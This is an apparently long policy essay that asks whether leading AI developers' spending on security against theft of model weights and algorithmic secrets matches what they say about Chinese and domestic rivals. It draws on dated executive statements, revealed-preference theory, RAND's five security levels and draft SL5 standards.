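# Testing whether AI developers' security spending matches their stated fears of rivals

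## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several of their leaders say openly that the technology could be very dangerous. They often defend moving fast anyway by arguing that someone worse would otherwise get there first, usually China but sometimes a less careful competitor.

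Anyone can check that defence by seeing how well a company's security matches its stated fear of rivals. A trained model is a computer file, and the methods for building it are in documents and in people's heads, so a rival who cannot build such a model might steal one. A developer (the usual word for a company that builds these models) that fears a rival's success should therefore work hard to prevent theft.

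Critics who find the fit poor have the makings of an accusation. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Developers say that a rival's success would be dangerous.
2. Theft of a developer's models or methods would hand the rival that success, or a good part of it.
3. A developer that means what it says will therefore guard hard against theft.
4. Developers guard poorly.
5. So the fear is not what drives them.

People often reason this way about each other, and there is nothing wrong with the form of the argument. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are questions of fact, though 4 is hard to check because companies do not publish their weaknesses. Premise 3 is the most likely to fail. It holds only for a developer that accepts premise 2, thinks guarding would work, and can pay for it without losing the race it says it must win.

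The conclusion also covers two different possibilities. Executives might feel the fear but let speed and revenue outweigh it, or they might not feel it and use it as a pretext. A shortfall is a gap between the security a fear calls for and the security a developer has. It would take much less for a shortfall to be decent evidence of the first possibility than of the second.

### Aschenbrenner's complaint, and the sceptics'

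The best-known statement of the mismatch is "Lock Down the Labs", an essay on security from Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, wrote that the leading American developers claimed they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields) within the decade. They also stressed that American leadership in AGI would be decisive for national security, yet they measured their defences against those of "random tech startups". Aschenbrenner called this "a real mental dissonance" and described people at the companies smirking as they agreed that of course they would all end up working in a bunker.

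Much of this rests on Aschenbrenner's own word, and it describes the companies of 2024. He also forecast that within 12 to 24 months the developers would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party. That window closed in June 2026, and the public evidence does not settle whether the forecast came true. The American lead is short, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected a lead of years if the companies kept their secrets. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US government commission, put Chinese models about half a year behind. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the former White House AI czar David Sacks put the gap at six to nine months.

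But a short lead has more than one possible cause. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy as if theft alone explained their progress. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, also described their use of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights.

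The conclusion Aschenbrenner drew from the mismatch matters more for the test than the forecast does. He fully accepts the fear and argues that, with the rival so dangerous and the developers' security so weak, security must rise, first to the standard of a secretive hedge fund and eventually, with government help, to that of a military base. Situational Awareness attributes the developers' failure to do this already to startup habits and a commons problem, in which a precaution that slows one developer by 10% hurts it against its competitors, even where the country would gain if every developer took it. The mismatch can therefore arise even if no developer is lying about its fears.

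Sceptics conclude that the same companies' fear is a pretext, or at least convenient. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that companies have used warnings about China to resist regulation and win contracts. In 2017, it reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One official later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The article grants that some of the people giving these warnings believe them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who accepts that there is a race, complains that industry leaders are inconsistent because they play up China when this helps them avoid regulation, then sell it their best technology when that is profitable.

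Neither of these writers bases the case on security. The argument that leaks show the stated fear of China to be a pretext appears in more polemical writing. For example, *Watch What They Do*, by the blogger pulpitfortruth, lists leaks alongside sales to China and departing staff as proof that "beat China" is a device for making the public pay. These items deserve different weights, because a company chooses to make a sale but can be blamed for a leak only for doing too little to prevent it.

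Aschenbrenner's conduct shows how easily one act can support opposite readings. After publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. A sceptic can call the fund a motive for spreading alarm, but someone who believed the essays would also invest this way.

### What a thief could take

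Premise 2 depends on what there is to steal. The most valuable single item is a model's weights. A model is essentially an enormous formula with a vast number of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers run huge quantities of text and other data through the formula on thousands of specialised chips, while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. The weights are the final numbers. Nearly all the cost goes into finding them, but they can then be stored in a file. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes theft inconvenient but possible.

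Whoever copies that file gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but can also modify it and remove the developer's safeguards.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, such as a design, a sequence of training steps or a way of cleaning data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. On that trend, two years of improvements reduce the required computing power to roughly an eighth. A rival that obtained two years' worth of another developer's unpublished methods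 would get the same reduction without doing the research.

The value of a stolen model or method depends on who steals it. Someone who steals a model's weights has one working model immediately. A stolen method can be used in every model the thief builds afterwards, but building one takes chips, data and good engineers. So a well-equipped Chinese company might gain more from the methods than from the weights, while a terrorist group could do very little with the methods.

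Weights and methods also leak differently. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods turn up in code, chat messages, slides and the memory of everyone who works with them, and an important one may take only Toner's "few sentences" to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how complicated it is. The attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts who advised the study rated human routes, such as spying and careless talk, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

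Aschenbrenner illustrates the point with a historical parallel about a single measurement. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and, after Leo Szilard pressed for secrecy, reluctantly left the result unpublished. A German team then got the same measurement wrong. With no published result to check against, the German bomb project gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water. Situational Awareness treats this as the error that doomed the project.

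Secrets like these are hard to keep, but some businesses do keep them. Aschenbrenner reports that quantitative trading firms keep their advantage even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe it out. This bears on premise 3, because a developer might otherwise reply that no precaution would have helped.

### Rivals and insiders

A rival is anyone a developer says must not get ahead, whether a foreign state, a foreign company or another domestic developer. Rivals vary widely in their ability to steal. China's intelligence services can bribe, threaten and break in. An American competitor can simply hire people, and Toner notes that researchers who change jobs frequently carry methods from one company to another. A developer that fears China therefore needs different security from one that fears a careless domestic firm. RAND's scale of security levels can describe that difference,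 with levels running from SL1 (stopping amateurs) to SL5 (plausibly stopping the most capable states).

The rival must also want what the developer has. Lohn describes China's motives as mixed. Its government blocks American AI services and limits purchases of American chips, and its companies compete by spreading cheap models that are good enough. But China is also actively trying to acquire American expertise, hardware and models, and its reasons for theft are growing. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, stealing it became the only way for China to find out what the model could do. A developer that publicly warns that China is racing to win would have trouble arguing that Beijing had little interest in its files, unless it could explain why a state in such a hurry would not steal them.

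An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier with legitimate access who could steal or leak confidential information. Linwei Ding, found guilty in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google while working there, is an obvious example, but many insiders are more ordinary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count staff who let things slip in conversation or at conferences as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot remove. Vetting, meaning checks on a person's identity, history and exposure to pressure, may catch a spy but does much less to prevent careless talk.

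### Revealed preference and its limits

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they value. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). If a shopper could afford either of two baskets and took one, the shopper has revealed a preference for it. Much of the appeal is that economists can infer the preference without asking the shopper. By the same reasoning, a developer that could have bought better security but bought more chips instead has revealed that it values the chips more.

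The standard objection to inferring a preference from a choice is that one must also know what the chooser believed and which options were open. Sen (1973) made this criticism early on in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, and Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who swallows a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado. Someone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what he will eat next.

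The theory still has defenders, and Beck wrote the paper to rebut them. Models of consumer choice usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about what is on offer. No one can assume that a company knows everything relevant about the plans of a foreign intelligence service. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, adds that Sen's critique still holds outside consumer choice and markets, partly because agency can exist at several levels. This seems true of a company, where the chief executive who gives the speech about China, the manager who sets the security budget and the researchers who would hate working in a sealed room may all want different things.

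Conduct is still evidence of preference. Lehtinen (2013), reviewing Hausman's later account of preference, observes that Hausman keeps preference and choice rather closely connected. The observer only has to find out about the chooser's beliefs and options as well.

A householder tells the neighbours about a fear of burglars but leaves the front door unlocked every night. The householder may be pretending, may believe the door locks itself, may be waiting for a locksmith who can't come until March, or may know that the local burglars only use windows. The neighbours can look into this. If the door has a working bolt that takes a second to slide, and the householder knows the door is open, the neighbours can rule out most of the excuses. If only a steel door costing a year's wages would stop these burglars, the neighbours can infer little from its absence. And if the householder keeps citing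 burglars as the reason the council should pay for a bigger garage, the neighbours may fairly grow suspicious, although a person can both fear burglars and want a garage.

### The steps of the test

Carrying the check over to developers means gathering beliefs and options along with conduct. The order of work is:

1. **Record the stated fear.** Note who voiced it, when, which rival they named, what harm they expected and what they were asking for at the time.
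2. **Match the fear to a level of security.** Decide which thief the developer would have to stop, and whether it must protect weights, algorithmic secrets or both.
3. **Predict what a sincere developer would do.** Allow for its money, its alternatives and what it could have known. Write the prediction down before looking at the figures, because one written afterwards will fit anything.
4. **Measure what the developer does.** Look at spending, security staff, published commitments, vetting and the record of leaks.
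5. **Compare its other decisions.** See whether it helps or hinders the same rival elsewhere, for instance in what it sells and to whom.
6. **Judge the shortfall.** Ask how likely a gap of that size would be if the fear were sincere, and how likely if it were a pretext. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten insincere developers would show such a gap and so would six in ten sincere ones. Somebody who began at even odds should then move only to a 60% suspicion of insincerity.

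## Recording what each developer says about its rivals

A developer that warns about a rival may fear any of four things. The first is theft, where the rival takes the developer's models or methods. The second is that the rival will build the technology first, with its own people and chips. The third is carelessness, where the rival skips precautions and causes a disaster. The fourth is misuse, where the rival turns a working system against its own citizens or other countries.

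Only the fear of theft is a direct reason to spend on security. A developer afraid of being beaten can build faster or ask its government to keep chips from the rival. One afraid of a rival's carelessness can push for safety laws, and one afraid of misuse can try to keep democracies ahead. Security helps with these other fears only to the extent that theft would speed up the rival, which depends on the rival. A Chinese company half a year behind would gain roughly half a year by copying today's best weights. A careless American competitor with an equally good model would gain almost nothing, so its carelessness is little reason to spend more on security.

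A developer's own figures sometimes show how much theft would matter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the United States. He also guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year, which is faster than the halving every eight months in the RAND study. If he is right, obtaining a year's worth of unpublished methods would help a rival about as much as quadrupling its chips. The real gain would be smaller, since some methods become public anyway and the rival would discover others. Still, anyone who accepts Amodei's case for chip controls has a strong reason to guard methods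 too.

The essay never mentions stolen weights or methods. This omission means little, because the essay was about chips, and Amodei discussed technical defences against AI espionage with ChinaTalk the following month. An omission is worth recording only when a developer repeats it across many documents, including ones where the subject would naturally come up.

### How the race argument grew

Concern about careless rivals has helped to justify founding OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which now compete with one another. The first such rival was Google, another American company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Researchers alarmed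 by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic. Anthropic explains its reasoning in Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic thinks it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Musk, who had also left OpenAI, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that OpenAI was training its AI to lie and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken safety seriously. Musk announced xAI three months later.

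China became part of the argument in 2017, when its State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer traces how American companies have since invoked competition with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Defence contractors made similar warnings as they sought Pentagon work. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website on which opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

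Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The best evidence for this is that policymakers have cited the race with China in support of opposite policies. Under President Biden, they used it to justify withholding advanced chips from China. Under President Trump, officials and chipmakers have used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible, and Nvidia argues that America "wins" by sharing.

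The race argument supports what everyone making it already wanted, so a speaker's use of it is weak evidence that they believe it. But that doesn't show they are insincere, since people can sincerely hold beliefs that are useful to them. This history is a reason to go back to each speaker's own words and note what they wanted at the time.

### The dated statements

Altman drew the clearest link between the fear and security in a Washington Post article of July 2024. He presented the future of AI as a choice between a world led by the United States and its allies and one led by authoritarian governments, and proposed a coalition of democracies to secure the better outcome. The first need he listed for the coalition was strong security at American AI companies, to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. His statement is unusually helpful for the test because he has already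 accepted premise 3 (that a developer that means what it says will guard hard against theft).

Zuckerberg rejected that premise in the same week. At the time, Meta published the weights of its leading models for anyone to download, and critics said this helped China. Zuckerberg replied in an open letter that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to make stealing one hard. He concluded that closing the models would handicap America and its allies without keeping the models from China. Weak security at Meta would not contradict this statement.

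Google's leaders have been vaguer. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead, but they named no country. The same announcement introduced new AI principles that no longer included Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, so Google too mentioned rivalry while removing a restriction on itself.

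OpenAI was blunter the next month in its submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in support of each of its proposals, which included faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data.

Anthropic has the fullest record of such statements. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap. He also accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract trade secrets. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked the CCP first among the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power, followed by democracies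 that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He also made the usual argument for speed, that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast".

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) contains all four fears. It warns that China could draw level with America by 2028 and use AI for automated repression and military advantage. On carelessness, it reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. On theft, it calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage". It asks policymakers for tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and support for exporting American AI,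 but none of these requests is about protecting weights.

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, Anthropic describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). It also warns investors that competitors in less regulated regions may innovate and grow faster.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Rival named | Fear | Policy asked for |
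|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman, private email to Musk | Google | Being beaten | None; a new AI project |
| April 2018 | Zuckerberg, US Senate (Transformer) | Chinese companies | Being beaten | Fewer limits on innovation |
| April 2023 | Musk, television interview | OpenAI, Google | Carelessness | Government oversight of AI |
| July 2024 | Altman, newspaper readers | Authoritarian governments | Theft, being beaten, misuse | US-led coalition, with strong security |
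| July 2024 | Zuckerberg, open letter | China | Theft, thought hard to stop | Freedom to publish weights |
| January 2025 | Amodei, public essay | China | Being beaten, misuse | Chip export controls |
| February 2025 | Hassabis and Manyika, company blog | None | Being beaten | Cooperation among democracies |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, White House (Transformer) | CCP | Being beaten, misuse | Data centres, government adoption, looser copyright |
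| December 2025 | Chhabra, US Senate | CCP | Being beaten, distillation | Controls on chips and chipmaking tools |
| January 2026 | Amodei, public essay | CCP first, AI companies fourth | Misuse | No sales of chips, tools or data centres to the CCP |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, policymakers | CCP and Chinese developers | All four | Chip controls, action on distillation, AI exports |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, investors | State-backed thieves, copiers, less regulated competitors | Theft, being beaten | None |

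In the policy documents, theft mostly means distillation, which a government can help to punish. Theft of weights, which a developer must largely prevent by itself, gets more attention in the prospectus. This difference may reflect the purpose of policy papers, though sceptics may read more into it. Companies write these papers to ask governments for things, and it would be odd to lead with a request for help with their own security.

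### Why the audience matters

A lobbying paper costs little to write, and nobody can sue a company for using one to exaggerate the threat from a rival. Congressional testimony is a little riskier because lying to Congress is a crime, but prosecutors don't pursue people over pessimistic forecasts.

A share prospectus is different because investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 over an untrue statement of an important fact in a registration statement, or an omission that makes it misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who states an opinion also states a fact, namely that they hold that opinion. A company that professed a fear in its prospectus without feeling it could therefore be making a false statement and be liable for damages. The test addresses a similar question about whether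 developers hold the fears they state. The liability begins when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was still marked as incomplete and subject to change when the company filed it on 26 October.

But the law also punishes omissions, which pushes companies to list every hazard they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A warning about spies in a section that long shows that the company thought the danger worth disclosing, but not that its chief executive is very worried about it. The warning is also mildly flattering to the company, because it implies that foreign governments want to steal its technology.

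Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic says its business will lose to competitors unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to create high-tech surveillance states. The pressure to move fast that Mowshowitz describes comes from competitors in general, whereas the May paper focused mainly on China. Both pressures can be real, but the record should list them separately, because the risk that OpenAI wins customers first calls for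 very different security from the risk that Beijing reaches military supremacy first.

OpenAI's prospectus may eventually provide a comparison. The company confidentially submitted a draft in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026), but outsiders can't use it until OpenAI publishes it.

Some statements are credible because they are awkward for the speaker. Amodei lists AI companies among the dangers, which invites regulation of Anthropic, and admits that it is "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one. A warning about China in a request for looser copyright rules lacks this kind of credibility because it supports what the speaker is asking for.

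### Is China racing for AGI?

Some China specialists think the developers have misread their rival. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In the latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics, though some leaders, such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, do talk about AGI.

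On the other side, Chhabra cites a Politburo session in April 2025 at which Xi Jinping conceded that China lacked key core technologies and urged officials to "face up to the gap". Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. This evidence shows that the Chinese government is determined to catch up in AI, but not that it is racing for AGI. In its May paper, Anthropic cautions that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage.

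Those who doubt that China is racing to build AGI also apply a revealed-preference test. They argue that a country bent on AGI would pool its chips, and China hasn't. But a choice reveals a preference only among the options available. Brookings itself explains China's approach partly by necessity, since export controls and weaker finances keep Chinese companies from matching American spending.

I think the sceptics have the better of it on China's published plans, and that unpublished ones are much harder to judge.

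The test doesn't require knowing whether developers' claims about their rivals are true, because it compares their security spending with what they say. A company that tells senators China is racing to overtake America is obliged to act as if it believes that, and a company that sincerely believed it would spend on security even if the belief were mistaken.

How much theft matters depends partly on whether China is putting everything it has into AGI. If it is, it may get there by itself, and good security would only delay it. If it isn't, copying American work becomes its most likely route to the most powerful models, so protecting that work matters more. A government that doesn't want AGI could still steal the work to get better cyberweapons or cheaper products.

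### From a statement to predictions

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is a good example because it names the rival, gives dates and describes how much a lead would matter. Anthropic says that American models are at least several months ahead, that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be within reach, and that such a lead would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028.

Anthropic would have reason to spend something on security even if it did not fear China, because any company wants to keep criminals out and stop customers from cloning its product. A prediction that Anthropic will fight distillation is therefore a weak test of that fear. TweakTown reports that Amodei again asked for a crackdown on distillation in a 2026 post about open models, but a purely commercial company would want the same. A prediction is useful when it concerns conduct that only the stated fear would explain.

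The paper supports at least three of these:

1. **Anthropic will protect its best weights against the Chinese state, and its most dangerous models most of all.** The paper warns that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the CCP could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. A thief who copied Mythos would give the CCP the same tool. Lohn adds that AI companies now hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, which a sincere developer would guard as well. Defences designed only to stop criminals would count against the prediction, and so would treating Mythos like any other product.
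2. **It will restrict who can see its most valuable methods, even at some cost to research.** Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds into an advantage in methods, and from there into a durable lead. Leaked methods would break that chain. If most technical staff could read about the most important unpublished advances without needing them for their work, the prediction would fail.
3. **It will do much of this before 2028.** Anthropic expects transformative AI by then and thinks 2026 may prove to be America's "breakaway opportunity". Spending on security against states should therefore be rising already. A plan to reach that standard in 2030 would suit a developer with a much more relaxed view of the future.

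## Matching each fear to a level of security

Checking whether a developer defends its weights against the Chinese state, and not just against criminals, requires knowing how the two defences differ. The common yardstick is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Many leading developers now use the standard it set, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the study's lead author, Sella Nevo. That is RAND's account of its own influence, but later plans for protecting AI from foreign states also build on the study's security levels.

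### RAND's five levels

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists. With their help, the team listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine groups. Four groups cover conventional hacking: running malicious code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and getting around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the file. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation), interception of data, physical entry, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting or blackmailing staff. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 ways.

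The team also defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. A defence against a route first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers were rated above 1 for that route. Eight routes were rated 1 for every class except the two classes of state attacker, so a developer that fears only criminals can ignore them.

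Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Resources of one operation | Representative measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
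| SL3 | Criminal gangs, corporate spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with good access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, sign-off by several people for sensitive access, a programme to detect insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as tapping communications | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
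| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware only from extremely reliable sources |

The security levels are not evenly spaced. An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker, so a developer only one level short can still be badly underprotected. The budgets also understate what states can do, because spy agencies reuse their tools. Once an agency has found a secret flaw in widely used software, exploiting it against one more target costs little.

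SL2 assumes that the thief is an outsider, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level. Protection against insiders begins at SL3 and depends heavily on reducing the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo illustrated the risk in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights and the chief executive is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be 98% sure of each one.

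Extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent network security may still lose its model weights to a bribed engineer, so its overall security level is roughly that of its weakest defence. A company's list of security achievements can be long and still leave out the gap a thief would exploit.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. A finding that a developer falls short of SL3 therefore has firmer expert support than a finding that it has reached SL4 but not SL5.

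### Guarding algorithmic secrets

The 2024 study covers only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, keeping the five levels and the five classes of attacker. They count 44 attack routes, six of which they added for secrets. These include former employees taking knowledge with them, strangers drawing researchers out in conversation, and people reading screens over researchers' shoulders.

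Secrets are harder to lock away than weights because people have to know them to do their work. People can use a model while its weights stay on a server, but researchers can't improve a method they don't know, and engineers need to know it to implement it.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2, the developer informally limits knowledge to the teams that need it. At level 3, it draws up lists of who may know what, labels its documents and watches for information crossing between groups. At level 4, encryption separates the groups, so a spy who gets hired learns about only one area. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive groups. This is especially awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas.

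Levels 1 and 2 mostly match ordinary good practice, such as encrypted disks, multifactor login and proper procedures when employees leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already do these things. Because these measures are ordinary practice, they are very weak evidence that a developer means what it says about rivals.

Level 3 starts to inconvenience staff, for example by banning personal devices for AI research, but a company can adopt it and still operate recognisably as a company. Level 4 adds shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships. Level 5 rules out remote work on the protected methods and includes living quarters on site.

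A developer can reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on secrets because it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. That choice might suit a developer that fears terrorists, but it would be a poor match for one that fears well-equipped Chinese companies, which might gain more from the secrets. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* also rates the two separately, and anyone carrying out the test should do the same.

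### Plans for reaching SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a two-to-three-year national effort led from the White House. It would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings, and shared services such as quarterly exercises in which government hackers attack the developers' systems to find weaknesses. The government would first build small pilot centres that run models but do not train them from scratch, then full-scale centres that it would own and operate in partnership with private companies.

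Nevo wants developers to have everything ready for SL5, but does not ask them to adopt it at once. This "optionality" would let developers or the government raise security quickly if AI became strategically vital, and it need not slow research now. Nevo expects companies to underinvest if left to themselves, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others and because of the commons problem that Aschenbrenner described.

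The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has the same aim. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not be ready by the time AI automates AI research.

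The task force's main product so far is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The first version, dated March 2026, adds to a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST. The web edition lists 43 controls (required safeguards) in 10 families, covering only what developers must plan years ahead.

The design puts the weights in sealed enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. A link that passes 100 kilobytes a second could carry roughly 16,000 words of text every second, plenty for most research uses, but a five-terabyte model would take about 19 months to get through. An intruder would face that limit even if no one noticed the break-in.

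This protection has two large drawbacks. The cap may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because people would have to carry any large amount of data between the enclaves on encrypted disks. And because nothing on the network is open to the public, a developer could not sell access to a model running there in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less as AI takes over AI research, because more of a model's value will then come from the developer's own use of it. It would still matter to a developer that depends on selling its best model to customers.

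Three parts of the standard take years to put in place.

- **Buildings.** The rooms follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. They have soundproof walls, normally no windows, and shielding against the radio signals that computers give off, which builders should design in from the start as far as practicable. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes a similar point about data centres in general, that building security in from the outset is simpler and cheaper. It also warns that the centres now going up are not on track to withstand advanced states.
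- **Chips.** An AI chip should protect a model even from the computer that hosts it. Chipmakers must put that protection into the design before manufacturing begins, so developers have to ask for it years ahead. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host's processor for this, and chipmakers' commercial security models exclude physical attacks.
- **Staff.** Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A developer would need to find, check and keep enough such people to run a data centre around the clock. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

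They also doubt that anyone can yet reliably detect data that an enemy has poisoned to corrupt a model, and they leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites would withstand an attack by a state. The standard is a preliminary draft and may change substantially.

In its acknowledgments, the task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief for their contributions. This is useful to the test because neither company could easily claim later that it didn't know what SL5 involved, though it does not mean that either endorses the standard. According to MATS, a research programme, Thiergart's team is now working with leading developers on mock SL5 data centres.

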